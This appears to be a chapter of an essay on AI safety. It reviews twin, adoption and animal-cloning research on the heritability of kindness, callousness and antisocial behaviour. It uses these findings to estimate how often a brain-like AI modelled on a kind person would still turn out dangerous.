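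This means that the estimate of 1% to 10% applies to the human design combined with a modern culture that has already outlawed slavery. Before modern times, a great many societies accepted slavery or the killing of captives, so the risk would be much higher for a mind of the same design raised in a society picked at random from history. It might be tens of per cent, though nobody has the data to calculate it.

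An emulation would inherit its donor's culture, but the makers of a brain-like AI would have to supply one. They couldn't assume that an AI with human social drives would see people as members of its own group. People with those same drives have excluded each other over differences as slight as skin colour, and an AI would differ from people much more than that.

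## How much of the difference comes from genes, upbringing and chance?

Most of the variation in altruism and trust is between people in the same country, who grew up under much the same laws and customs. National culture can't explain these differences, which leaves genes, upbringing and chance. Psychologists mostly study twins and adopted children to separate the three.

### How the twin method works

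Identical twins share practically all their DNA, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins resemble each other in kindness more than fraternal twins do, the extra resemblance presumably comes from their genes.

The method divides the variance in a trait into three shares that add up to 1. A is the heritability, the share of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. C is the shared environment, which is whatever makes children raised in the same home alike, such as their parents' income and rules. E is the non-shared environment, which is whatever makes even identical twins raised together differ. Hur and Rushton (2007), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, give the examples of an illness or a chance friendship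 that only one twin has. E also includes measurement error, since a careless answer about one twin makes the pair look less alike.

Identical twins have all of A and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of A and all of C. Their correlations should therefore be:

r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves A/2, and the three shares follow:

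A = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal))

C = r(identical) − A

E = 1 − r(identical)

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.50 on a questionnaire about honesty, and fraternal twins at 0.30. Heritability is then 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40. The shared environment accounts for 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, and the non-shared environment for the remaining 0.50. If the fraternal twins had also correlated at 0.50, heritability would be zero and all the resemblance would come from the shared environment.

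Researchers now usually fit these equations to all their data at once with a statistical model, which also gives a margin of error. The margin is very wide in small studies, because doubling the gap between two correlations also doubles its error. With 100 pairs of each kind, the margin around the 0.40 in the example would be about 0.46 either way, so the true figure could be zero. With 5,000 pairs of each kind, the margin would be about 0.07.

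### What parents, teachers and twins report

For *The prosocial personality and its facets*, Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015) asked the mothers of 183 pairs of 7-year-old Israeli twins about their children's sharing, helping, kindness, empathy and concern for others. Children who scored high on one of these tended to score high on the rest, so the researchers used a statistical model to isolate what the five had in common. They estimated that this general prosociality was 69% heritable and that the shared environment contributed nothing. Kindness, which here meant a warm attitude to other people, was the exception among the five. The shared environment accounted for 35% of its variance.

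Hur and Rushton got a somewhat lower heritability estimate, 55%, from mothers of 514 pairs of South Korean twins aged 2 to 9, and attributed the other 45% to the non-shared environment. They also describe a study of 9,424 pairs in which the heritability of prosocial behaviour rose from 32% at age 2 to 61% at age 7, while the influence of the shared environment fell from 47% to 3%. Heritability may rise despite the extra years of upbringing because older children have more say in how they spend the day and with whom, and may choose things that suit their temperament.

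Callousness is closer to what would make a copied mind dangerous. Psychologists measure it in children as callous-unemotional traits, such as showing no guilt and not caring about other people's feelings. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* (Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues, 2016) reviews the earlier twin studies, including one by Essi Viding and colleagues that used teachers' ratings of British 7-year-olds.

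Viding and colleagues started with very callous children and looked at how callous their twins were, whereas ordinary heritability mostly describes differences between fairly normal children. If the callous children averaged 2 SDs above the mean, their identical twins 1.4 SDs and their fraternal twins 0.8 SDs, the identical twins would be 0.7 times as far from the mean as the callous children, and the fraternal twins 0.4 times as far. Doubling the difference between 0.7 and 0.4 gives 0.6, so genes would account for about 60% of the gap between the callous group and everybody else.

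These numbers are invented, but the real result was similar, at 67%. For children who were both callous and antisocial it was 81%, and for children who were antisocial but not callous it was 30%. This suggests that callous children get into trouble for different reasons from other children. But the margins of error on the last two figures overlap, at 50% to 112% and −10% to 70%.

Other studies of callous children disagree with Viding's. When Tuvblad and colleagues asked preschool teachers about 1,189 Swedish 5-year-olds, they found callousness to be 25% heritable, with 48% due to the shared environment. They think the children's age may matter. Another possible reason is that the same teacher often rated both twins, which could make even fraternal twins look alike. In a British study that followed children from 7 to 12, genes accounted for 78% of the variation in whether boys stayed highly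 callous. For girls the estimate was 0%, with 75% due to the shared environment, though few girls stayed highly callous and the margins of error were very wide.

Studies of adults mostly rely on self-reports. *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences* (Dotterer, Vazquez and colleagues, 2023) measured psychopathy in 1,842 Finnish twins with a questionnaire that included statements such as "I never feel guilty over hurting others". Genes accounted for 28–36% of the variation in the different parts of psychopathy, and the shared environment for at most 7%.

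Researchers have studied antisocial behaviour, such as fighting and stealing, far more. In 2002 Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman pooled 51 twin and adoption studies of it and attributed 41% of the variance to genes, 16% to the shared environment and 43% to the non-shared environment. *Genetic and environmental influences on conduct and antisocial personality problems in childhood* (Wesseldijk, Bartels and colleagues, 2017) used a Dutch register of 17,513 twin pairs to compare different ages.

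| Measure | Age and source of the reports | Genes | Shared environment | Non-shared environment and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prosociality (Knafo-Noam and colleagues) | 7, mothers | 69% | 0% | 31% |
| Prosocial behaviour (Hur and Rushton) | 2–9, mothers | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Callousness (Tuvblad and colleagues) | 5, teachers | 25% | 48% | 27% |
| Conduct problems (Wesseldijk and colleagues) | 9–10, mothers | 43% | 44% | 13% |
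| Conduct problems (Wesseldijk and colleagues) | 13–18, the twins | 49% | 0% | 51% |
| Antisocial problems (Wesseldijk and colleagues) | Adults, the twins | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Psychopathic traits (Dotterer and colleagues) | Adults, the twins | 28–36% | 0–7% | About two thirds |

In the Dutch figures, the shared environment seems to lose all its influence between ages 10 and 16. Growing up may be part of the reason, but the people filling in the questionnaire also changed. A mother who is quick to call something a fight will give both twins high scores. This makes identical and fraternal twins alike look more similar, and the added similarity shows up in the estimates as shared environment. Once each twin answered separately, the correlation between identical twins fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

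### When twins play for money

Heritability is much lower when researchers observe what people do with money. In a trust game, the first player decides how much money to send to a stranger, the experimenter multiplies it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. David Cesarini and colleagues published two such experiments in 2008, one with Swedish twins and one with American. A later overview, *Genetic Architecture of Economic Preferences* (Cesarini, 2012), put the heritability of trust, altruism and bargaining behaviour at about 20%, compared with about 30% for income and 40% for education.

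Other games give similar results. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* (Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues, 2015), twins contributed to a common fund. Heritability was fairly small, but it was larger when the twins knew that other players had contributed a lot. Games and ratings also gave different results within a single group of Dutch children aged 7 to 9. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* (van der Meulen, Wierenga and colleagues, 2020) found that parents' ratings of their children were 45% heritable for prosocial behaviour and 59% for empathy. When an experiment gave the children a chance to compensate another player for unfair treatment, neither genes nor the shared environment had a significant influence on what they did.

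A large part of the gap is probably noise. If someone makes only one decision, it may depend on their mood or on whether they understood the rules, whereas a mother has years of behaviour to go on. Random error makes identical twins look less alike and lowers the measured heritability:

measured heritability = true heritability × reliability

Reliability here is the correlation between two measurements of the same person. Suppose that genes account for 40% of the lasting differences in generosity, and that two decisions by the same person correlate at 0.5, which is about what Falk and colleagues report for single survey questions. The measured heritability would then be 20%. This correction only makes sense if a lasting disposition influences the decisions, which does seem to be the case. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, found that among more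 than 7,000 people in four countries, those who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others.

The 69% in the Israeli study is less affected by noise because it applies to what five scales have in common, which excludes most of the error in each scale. But some of the gap between 40% and 69% would remain without noise, and van der Meulen and colleagues suggest another reason for it. Parents describe how a child behaves across many situations, while an experiment tests one. Someone might be generous to friends for partly genetic reasons and still treat an anonymous stranger in a laboratory according to what they think the rules are.

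Trust is the most confusing case. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, asked 1,012 Dutch twins and their relatives whether they agreed with statements such as "I completely trust most other people". The heritability was 5%, not significantly different from zero. The differences in people's answers can't all be noise, because among those who answered twice, two months apart, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.76. Van Lange and colleagues argue that trust is largely a belief about other people and depends on how others have behaved. However, Wootton, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents*, found a heritability of 57% in more than 7,000 British teenagers. The ages and questions differed, but that hardly seems enough to explain so large a gap.

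In *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not*, some female twins decided how much of their own money to send to another player, and others decided how much of the other player's money to take. Genes but not upbringing helped to explain how much they sent, and the reverse was true of how much they took. The researchers treat taking as a sign of distrust, but it could equally be a sign of greed, in which case the result would hint that families do affect whether people exploit strangers. The experiment would need repeating before anyone relied on it.

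### How much is really chance

The non-shared environment accounts for the largest share of variation in most studies of adults, but this share is also the least informative, because it combines real differences between twins with measurement error. For example, identical twins among the Dutch adults correlated at 0.42 for antisocial problems. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.75, which is a reasonable assumption for one of this kind, the twins' lasting dispositions would correlate at 0.42/0.75, or 0.56. The non-shared environment would then account for 44% of the lasting differences, compared with 58% of the measured ones.

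Some of the remaining difference may be temporary. Wesseldijk and colleagues had self-reports of antisocial behaviour from many of the same twins as teenagers and as adults. The non-shared influences at the two ages correlated at only 0.14, while the genetic influences correlated at 0.67. Genes accounted for 80% of the stability in antisocial behaviour over these years. So whatever makes one identical twin behave worse than the other at 16 has mostly gone by the late twenties, and it may only have been a bad week or a careless answer. New differences have appeared by then, but we can't tell from these studies whether they last longer.

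### Adopted children

Adoption separates genes from upbringing more directly, since an adopted child gets genes from one couple and a home from another. Tehrani and Mednick's *Genetic Factors and Criminal Behavior* describes the best-known study of this kind, which Mednick, Gabrielli and Hutchings published in 1984. The study used court records for 14,427 Danish adoptees and their biological and adoptive parents. The table shows the share of adopted sons with at least one conviction.

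| | Adoptive parents had no conviction | An adoptive parent had a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Biological parents had no conviction | 13.5% | 14.7% |
| A biological parent had a conviction | 20.0% | 24.5% |

When the adoptive parents had clean records, a biological parent's conviction raised a son's risk of conviction from 13.5% to 20%. The effect is real across a group but a weak guide to any individual, because four in five sons with a convicted biological parent had no conviction themselves. The effect was clear only for property crime, and the researchers found no significant link between biological parents and sons for violence, which matters more here. But violent convictions are rarer, which makes a link harder to detect, and Tehrani and Mednick cite a reanalysis of Danish twins that put the heritability of violent offending at 50%.

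Having a convicted adoptive parent made almost no difference to crime among sons whose biological parents had clean records. Many people concluded that upbringing hardly matters for crime, but later evidence is against that conclusion, and so is an earlier sample from Copenhagen. In that sample, according to the National Research Council's *Danish Adoption Studies* (1994), 27.1% of sons whose adoptive fathers had a criminal record had one too, compared with 14.5% of the others.

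*The Origins of Intergenerational Associations in Crime* (Hjalmarsson and Lindquist, 2011) offers a convincing explanation for the Danish result. The study used 35 years of crime records on adopted sons born in Sweden between 1943 and 1967, and found that both biological and adoptive parents mattered. The Danish data covered only three years of crime, so many parents with convictions would have counted as law-abiding. When Hjalmarsson and Lindquist used only three years of their own data, the effect of the adoptive parents disappeared.

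*Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes*, a later Swedish study of 18,070 adoptees, also found effects of both the biological and the adoptive family. It reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) in two groups. The odds of a conviction were 1.5 times as high for adoptees with crime among their biological relatives, and 1.3 to 1.4 times as high for those with crime in their adoptive family.

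Genes probably account for most of the effect of biological parents. A mother who drinks or takes drugs in pregnancy can also harm the child before birth, but Hjalmarsson and Lindquist found that biological mothers and fathers contributed equally, and a father can't directly affect the womb.

Adoption studies also tend to underestimate the effect of upbringing. Agencies choose adoptive parents carefully, so a study that compares adoptive homes with each other is mostly comparing good homes with other good homes. *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations* covers Swedish families that researchers selected because the biological parents had serious problems. Of those biological parents, 42.2% had been convicted or suspected of a violent or property crime, compared with 5.1% of the adoptive parents.

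Comparing siblings avoids this difficulty. *Association between the childhood rearing environment and general and specific psychopathology factors* compared Swedish siblings from high-risk families, some raised by their parents and others in adoptive homes. The odds of being convicted or suspected of a crime were 0.57 times as high for the adopted siblings. If 30% of the siblings who stayed at home had been convicted or suspected, this would mean about 20% of the adopted ones. The adopted siblings might have differed from the start, for example if parents were more willing to give up a newborn than a child they already knew. Even so, the effect is much larger than one would expect from twin studies in which the shared environment contributes nothing.

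The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a twin study's estimate of the shared environment's effect depends on how much homes differ in its sample. Most homes are adequate, and if children do about equally well in any adequate home, the few terrible ones will hardly affect the estimate. Dotterer and colleagues found some support for this. The shared environment had more influence on psychopathic traits among twins who remembered harsh or neglectful parents.

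It is less certain whether parents can make a child callous, as opposed to merely badly behaved. Luke Hyde and colleagues studied this in 2016 with adopted children, so shared genes couldn't explain any effect of the adoptive parents. Dotterer and colleagues report that, in that study, warm and encouraging parenting predicted less callousness. It also weakened the effect of genetic risk inherited from biological mothers.

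Studies of twins whose parents treated them differently give mixed results. One found that the twin treated more harshly and less warmly tended to be more callous. Another followed twins from age 7 to 12 and found that differences in harsh discipline didn't predict later differences in callousness, once the researchers allowed for how callous the children already were. Parents may have been reacting to the child's callousness instead of causing it. In Dotterer and colleagues' study of adults, harsh parenting correlated with manipulation, recklessness and antisocial behaviour, but hardly at all with callousness (0.04–0.05). Warmth in early childhood may well help prevent callousness, but the evidence that harsh parenting makes people callous as adults is weak.

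### Is the twin method sound?

The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins in any way that affects the trait. Critics point out that parents often treat identical twins more alike and that identical twins spend more time together. Even a small violation of the assumption can matter, because the formula doubles any error in the difference between the two correlations. In the example with correlations of 0.50 and 0.30, if more similar treatment accounts for 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation, heritability is 0.30 instead of 0.40.

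One reply is that parents treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike. Researchers can also study identical twins who grew up apart, whose correlation estimates heritability directly. Tehrani and Mednick describe a study of 32 such sets, in which the correlation was 0.41 for childhood conduct problems and 0.28 for adult antisocial behaviour. These figures are close to those from twins raised together, although with so few sets each correlation is uncertain by about 0.3. The adoption studies, which don't rely on the assumption, also find a genetic influence on crime.

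Partner similarity causes an error in the other direction. If kind people tend to marry each other, their children inherit similar genes for kindness from both parents, and fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic differences. If they share 55%, the same two correlations give a heritability of 0.20/0.45, or 0.44, and the shared environment shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. Van Lange and colleagues included the twins' spouses in their study to allow for this, and still found hardly any genetic influence on trust.

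Rater bias is a more serious problem for the high heritability estimates based on mothers' ratings. A mother may give identical twins the same scores because she thinks of them as alike, and she may exaggerate the differences between fraternal twins by seeing one as kind and the other as difficult. Both habits would inflate the estimates. Hur and Rushton reply that exaggerated differences should spread out the scores of fraternal twins, but the spread in their data was no greater than for identical twins. They add that the mothers weren't certain which kind of twins they had.

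Some of the correlations still look suspicious. Among the Korean twins aged 7 to 9, identical twins correlated at 0.63 and fraternal twins at 0.03, which gives an impossible heritability of 120%. For empathic concern in the Israeli study, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.20, which gives 116%. Both groups were small, so chance could be partly responsible. Some genes may also have an effect only in certain combinations. Identical twins share all of these combinations but fraternal twins share few, which would widen the gap between the correlations even without any bias. We can't tell from these studies which explanation is right, which is a good reason not to put much weight on figures near 70%.

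### The missing heritability

Researchers can also estimate heritability from DNA. They record the common genetic variants of many unrelated people and check whether those who share slightly more variants are also slightly more alike. Strangers don't grow up in the same home, so the method doesn't depend on how anybody treats twins. For most behaviour it gives much lower estimates than twin studies, and geneticists call the difference the missing heritability.

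Wootton and colleagues used both methods on the same British teenagers. Common variants explained 21% of the genetic variance in general trust and 43% of the genetic variance in trust in friends, though the sample was too small for precise estimates. The gap between the two methods is even wider for antisocial behaviour. When Jorim Tielbeek and colleagues pooled data from about 85,000 people in 2022, common variants accounted for less than a tenth of the differences, whereas in most twin studies genes account for 40–50%.

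Sceptics conclude that twin studies have exaggerated heritability. Defenders reply that the DNA method misses rare variants and the effects of combinations of variants, and that pooling dozens of different questionnaires makes genetic effects harder to detect. The point about rare variants gained support in 2025, when Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues analysed the complete genomes, including rare variants, of almost 350,000 British people. Averaged over 34 traits, the DNA accounted for about 88% of the heritability they had estimated by comparing relatives.

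This result is less reassuring for moral dispositions, which are harder to measure accurately than height. It also comes from a comparison with estimates from relatives in general, which can be lower than those from twins. For callousness and generosity, most of the heritability is still missing. The twin estimates could be somewhat too high, but the results from adoption and from twins reared apart make it unlikely that they are entirely wrong.

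Genes probably account for 30–50% of the differences in adults' moral dispositions, as measured by questionnaires, and the shared environment for 0–15%. The remaining 35–70% reflects individual experience, chance and measurement error. These estimates are a judgement about people in rich modern countries with ordinary homes. For anyone growing a second mind from the same genetic design, how alike identical twins turn out matters more than the exact split between genes and upbringing, because the second mind would have every combination of genes that the first had.

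### Heritability is not fixity

Heritability is a ratio of variances, which Cesarini writes as Var(g)/Var(y), where y is the trait and g is the part of it that goes with genetic differences. If kindness has a heritability of 40%, then 40% of the variance in kindness within a population goes with genetic differences, not that 40% of a person's kindness is fixed at birth. The figure changes when the population or its circumstances change.

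Genes cause humans to grow two legs, but most people with only one leg lost the other through accident or illness, so the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero. Similarly, if a drive is essential to human decency and everybody has it, a twin study will find no heritability for it. Heritability estimates therefore don't show which human drives a brain-like AI would need.

Heritability can also rise without any genetic change. In the earlier example, genes accounted for 40 units of variance out of 100, the home for 10 and everything else for 50. If every child had an equally good home, the 10 units would disappear and heritability would rise to 40/90, or 44%. High heritability can be a sign that a society has already got rid of the worst environments.

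A trait can also be highly heritable while its average differs between cultures. The South Korean children had lower average scores for prosocial behaviour than Western children, but the heritability was about the same. Twin studies compare people within one culture, so they can't detect how much culture matters. A study of twins born in Mississippi in 1850, who all grew up with slavery, might have found that attitudes to slavery were quite heritable and that upbringing made little difference, even though growing up in another society would have changed nearly everyone's attitude.

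The same genes can also have different effects in different homes. Tehrani and Mednick report that in both Denmark and Sweden, adopted children whose biological parents were criminals were less likely to be convicted themselves if they grew up in better-off families. Hjalmarsson and Lindquist found a similar benefit from having an educated adoptive mother, but little sign that having a convicted adoptive parent made an inherited risk worse.

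Some genetic influence works through other people. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* (Aspé-Sánchez, Moreno and colleagues, 2016) describes three ways genes and surroundings come to match. Parents pass on genes and provide a home that reflects those genes. Children provoke reactions, as when a gloomy child puts others off and ends up alone. As people get older, they look for company and activities that suit them.

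The twin method attributes much of this to genes, even though it happens only because of how parents, teachers and friends respond to the child. A good-natured baby who smiles at everyone gets a lot of affection, which may help the baby become a kind adult. The developers of a brain-like AI could copy that good nature, but people might not respond to a machine in the same way.

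## Would the same design, grown again, have the same values?

If engineers could build every innate drive and learning method of an unusually kind person into a brain-like AI and raise it from infancy, it would be much like giving that person an identical twin born later. Twin correlations therefore offer a rough forecast of how the new mind would turn out. Nobody can do this yet, and a real project would probably copy the drives incompletely.

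### From twins to predictions

It helps to measure a moral disposition in SDs from the average. An average person scores 0, and someone who scores +2 is kinder than about 98% of people. If the donor scores z, and r is the correlation between donor and copy, then on a bell curve:

expected score of the copy = r × z

SD of the copy's score = √(1 − r²)

Someone at +2, for example, probably has helpful genes but probably also had good experiences that the copy won't repeat, so the copy's expected score is closer to the average. The second formula gives the remaining uncertainty.

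The invented twins in the last section correlated at 0.50 when raised together, and 0.10 of that came from sharing a home. These figures fit the estimates for adults fairly well, so r is about 0.50 for a copy raised in a home like the donor's and about 0.40 for one raised in a different but ordinary home. The table counts a score below −2 as dangerous, as in the earlier examples.

| Donor and upbringing | Expected score | SD | Chance of being worse than average | Chance of being below −2 |
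|---|---|---|---|---|
| No donor (a random person) | 0 | 1 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Donor at +2, similar home | +1.0 | 0.87 | 12% | 0.03% |
| Donor at +2, different ordinary home | +0.8 | 0.92 | 19% | 0.11% |
| Donor at −2, different ordinary home | −0.8 | 0.92 | 81% | 9.5% |

In the second row, the copy's expected score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. To be worse than average, the copy would have to score below 0, which is 1/0.87 = 1.15 of its own SDs below its expected score. This happens 12% of the time. The chance of scoring below −2 is one in 3,800, as in the first twin example.

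A good donor therefore makes disaster about 20 times rarer when the copy is raised in a different home, and about 85 times rarer in a similar one. But it does much less to make the copy good. Nearly one in five copies raised in a different home would be less kind than the average person, and only about one in ten would be as kind as the donor. Even with a bad donor, at −2, nine in ten copies would score above the threshold.

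The threshold of −2 is arbitrary. We estimated earlier that 1% to 10% of adults would be unsafe to copy. If the worst 1% of people are dangerous, the risk for a copy of the good donor in a different home is about 0.03%, and if the worst 10% are, it is about 1.2%. At the 0.11% risk that the −2 threshold gives, 10,000 separately grown minds would include about 11 dangerous ones.

People have already tried something similar with dogs. Boing Boing (2022) describes a study of cloned working dogs in South Korea, in which more than 90% of the clones that went through training kept the health and temperament the work requires. This is close to what the formula predicts. If the donors were at +2 and an average dog would just pass, 88% of clones would pass at r = 0.50. But that assumes a convenient pass mark, and the clones had professional training. *Insights from one thousand cloned dogs* (Olsson,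 Jeong and colleagues, 2022) also reports differences between clones and their donors, and between clones of the same donor.

### Measurement error and the far end of the curve

The table probably understates how closely a copy would resemble its donor, because it ignores measurement error. If a questionnaire's reliability is 0.75, as assumed earlier for the Dutch twins, a measured correlation of 0.50 implies a true correlation of 0.67. For a donor whose true score is +2, the chance that the copy is worse than average then falls from 12% to 3.7%, and the chance that it scores below −2 falls to about one in 260,000.

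But the same error affects the choice of donor. The true scores of people who score +2 on this questionnaire average about +1.7, because some of them scored too high by chance. With both effects included, the copy would be worse than average 7.9% of the time and below −2 about once in 18,000 times.

Nobody knows how much measurement error to correct for in twin correlations for callousness. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2018), in *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, compared parents' ratings of teenagers with the teenagers' own answers, and the two correlated at only 0.57. If all the disagreement were error, correcting for it would raise a twin correlation of 0.50 to nearly 0.9. That is probably too high, since a teenager may behave differently at home and with friends.

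A risk of one in 260,000 is also hard to believe because the bell curve assumes many small influences, and some influences on character may be large. Suppose that one person in 500 becomes dangerous because of something like a brain injury or a horrific childhood, whatever their genes. A copy with the same chance of these would face a risk of at least 0.2%, however good its donor was. That is about seven times the 0.03% in the table.

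Twin studies are too small to show how often a good donor's copy would be terrible. On the table's figures, researchers would need well over 100,000 pairs of identical twins to expect even one pair with one twin above +2 and the other below −2. The large Dutch register had 17,513 pairs, many of them fraternal. Data from thousands of ordinary twins support the forecast that a good donor's copy will usually be fairly decent, but the forecast of how often it will be terrible depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

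### Identical animals that behave differently

The non-shared environment includes both events that a careful designer could control and developmental noise, the small random variations in how a body and brain grow. Twin studies can't separate the two. Experiments on genetically identical animals come closer, because researchers can also keep the animals' surroundings nearly the same.

The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose daughters are clones. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) put newborn mollies into separate compartments of standardised tanks, with the same food and temperature. Seven weeks later they measured how far each fish swam in five minutes, testing each one four times. About 30% of the variation came from lasting differences between fish, and the rest was mostly variation in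 the same fish from one test to the next. The researchers had seen similar amounts of variation in a closely related species that isn't clonal.

Other mollies spent their first week or first four weeks in groups, and they differed from each other no more than the isolated ones did. The original analysis matched body sizes to the wrong fish, but Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf's *Author Correction* (2026) reports the same main results with the right sizes.

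*What makes each of us unique?* (Leao, Duque and Dietrich, 2024) describes an experiment that traced one such difference to the brains of fruit flies. Some neurons in the fly's visual system each connect to one of two areas, partly at random, so the wiring differs between flies and between the left and right sides of one fly's brain. The size of this left-right difference affected how well a fly steered towards an object, and each fly's behaviour was stable over time. But when the researchers bred from the most extreme flies, the offspring were no more extreme than any others, and every generation showed the full range of behaviour again.

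If some part of human kindness works this way, copying a kind person's genetic design would not pass that part on. However, these are fairly simple behaviours in small animals, and Leao and colleagues acknowledge that it is still mostly speculation how far such noise affects the mammalian brain.

Mice provide some evidence closer to the moral case. *Genetic mapping of escalated aggression in wild-derived mouse strain MSM/Ms* reports what happened when an unfamiliar male was put into the cages of males from two inbred strains. At the first meeting, 14 of 16 residents from the aggressive strain attacked, compared with 2 of 19 from the docile strain. The genetic design therefore had a very large effect on how likely a mouse was to attack, but it didn't determine what each mouse would do, since all 19 docile-strain residents had practically the same genes. One meeting is a noisy measure, though,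 and the two that attacked may not have been lastingly more aggressive than the rest.

Some variation that looks like noise comes from experiences nobody recorded. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* found that genetically similar mouse mothers care for their pups differently, and that these differences correlate with the pups' behavior. Individuals also create different experiences for themselves. In an experiment described in *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, identical mice shared one large enclosure, and how widely each mouse roamed accounted for 20% of the variation in how many new neurons it grew in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory.

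A rich environment seems to increase such differences. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, kept 40 identical mice in an enriched environment and 40 in standard cages for three months. For some of the traits they measured, the mice in the enriched environment differed more from each other than those in standard cages did. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get uniform results by raising minds in a stimulating and varied world.

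Even with these causes removed, a lot of variation may remain unexplained. Genetically identical fruit flies in standard laboratory conditions still prefer different odours, and *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* calls the ultimate source of these differences a mystery. Possible sources range from the random motion of molecules to how full the flies' food container was.

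Unlike a fly, a software mind could in principle be reproduced exactly, if engineers saved the random numbers they used and ran the same program again on the same data. They could also grow several minds, test them and duplicate the best one. But they still wouldn't know how a mind would turn out until they had grown it, and they couldn't exactly repeat experiences that came from live dealings with people. The tests could also miss problems, so a mind that passed them might still be unsafe.

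### Children from Romanian institutions

All the correlations in the table come from people raised in more or less adequate homes. The best evidence on worse conditions comes from children who spent their first months or years in Romanian state institutions under Nicolae Ceaușescu. Most of them had too little food, very poor hygiene and hardly any individual attention. After the regime fell in 1989, British families adopted some of them.

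In *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) followed 165 of these Romanian adoptees and 52 children adopted within Britain who had not suffered deprivation. They assessed both groups at 6, 11 and 15, and again in their early twenties. The Romanian children were up to 43 months old when they arrived. Their new families were mostly well-off and supportive, and only one adoption broke down.

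The comparison is unusually informative because how long a child stayed in an institution depended largely on when the regime fell, so children who left late were probably not very different at the start from those who left early. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in birth weight or in the few relevant genes they checked.

Romanian children who had spent less than six months in an institution turned out much like the British adoptees. At every age, those who had spent longer were more often inattentive and overactive, and more often had symptoms of autism, such as difficulty with communication. Many, again more than among the British adoptees at every age, also showed disinhibited social engagement, which means that they were too friendly with strangers, asked intrusive questions and didn't notice social boundaries. Years of good care did not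 remove these differences. Low IQ was much more common among the children who had spent longer in an institution at age 6, but no more common than among the British adoptees by adulthood. About a fifth of the longer-stay group (15 people) had no serious problem at any age.

These results suggest that ordinary human social behaviour depends on some care in early life as well as on human genes. Nearly every child gets that care, so its effect barely shows up in twin studies. Autism, for example, appears strongly genetic in twin studies, yet Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, report that 28 of the Romanian adoptees reached a threshold for marked autistic features by about age 12, apparently because of deprivation.

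The effects on morality are less clear. Parents reported more conduct problems, such as dishonesty and fighting, in the group with long deprivation as young adults, but the young adults themselves didn't. When Kumsta and colleagues measured callousness at about 15, the most callous adoptees hadn't spent significantly longer in institutions than the others, although the difference came close to significance and the sample was small. Only 3 of the 22 teenagers whom parents rated most callous had conduct disorder, a diagnosis of persistent antisocial behaviour. Kumsta and colleagues suggest that protective families may have kept callousness from turning into bad behaviour. If so, a callous copy might also behave well until it left its protective surroundings.

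A randomised trial provides stronger evidence that early care affects callousness. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers placed some children from Romanian institutions in high-quality foster care at an average age of 22 months, while others received the usual care. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues, 2023) reports that at age 12 the two groups didn't differ significantly in average callousness, but the children left in usual care were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off for high callousness. Boys benefited more from foster care, and their benefit seemed to depend more on whether carers responded to their distress than on how warm the carers were in general.

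This combination of results is odd if callousness follows a bell curve. Raising the share of highly callous children from 1% to 7% would normally require the average to rise by about 0.85 SDs, which should have been visible. Few children score that high, so the 7.2 may be partly due to chance. Or neglect may make a few children very callous and leave most almost unaffected, in which case the average would be a poor guide to the danger.

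### Raising a mind outside the range

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, tries to explain why ordinary upbringing seems to matter so little. He thinks the brain learns throughout life, guided by innate rewards that differ somewhat from person to person for genetic reasons. Parents can praise a child a few times a day, but they can't see the child's thoughts. The child's own brain can reward a defiant thought whenever it occurs. As people grow up, they try different friends, jobs and places, and tend to settle into whatever suits their innate rewards.

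If Byrnes is right, a copy with the same rewards as its donor should drift towards similar habits even after a different childhood, which would support using 0.40 for a different home. But he limits his claim to the normal range of upbringing, which excludes abuse and neglect. The Romanian adoptees are a good reason for that limit, because the effects of deprivation often lasted despite many years in good homes. Developers, unlike parents, could also control an AI's rewards directly, so its upbringing might matter far more than a child's does.

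The prediction formula applies only if copies grow up in the same range of environments as the twins, so that the average stays at 0. A new kind of upbringing could shift everyone's scores and move that average. Suppose that growing up as software in a company's data centre lowers everybody's score by 1 SD and changes nothing else. The copy of the donor at +2 would then have an expected score of 0.8 − 1, or −0.2, and a 2.5% chance of being below −2. That is slightly higher than the chance for a random person raised normally, so the upbringing would have cancelled the benefit of choosing an excellent donor. If scores fell by 2 SDs, the risk would be 19%.

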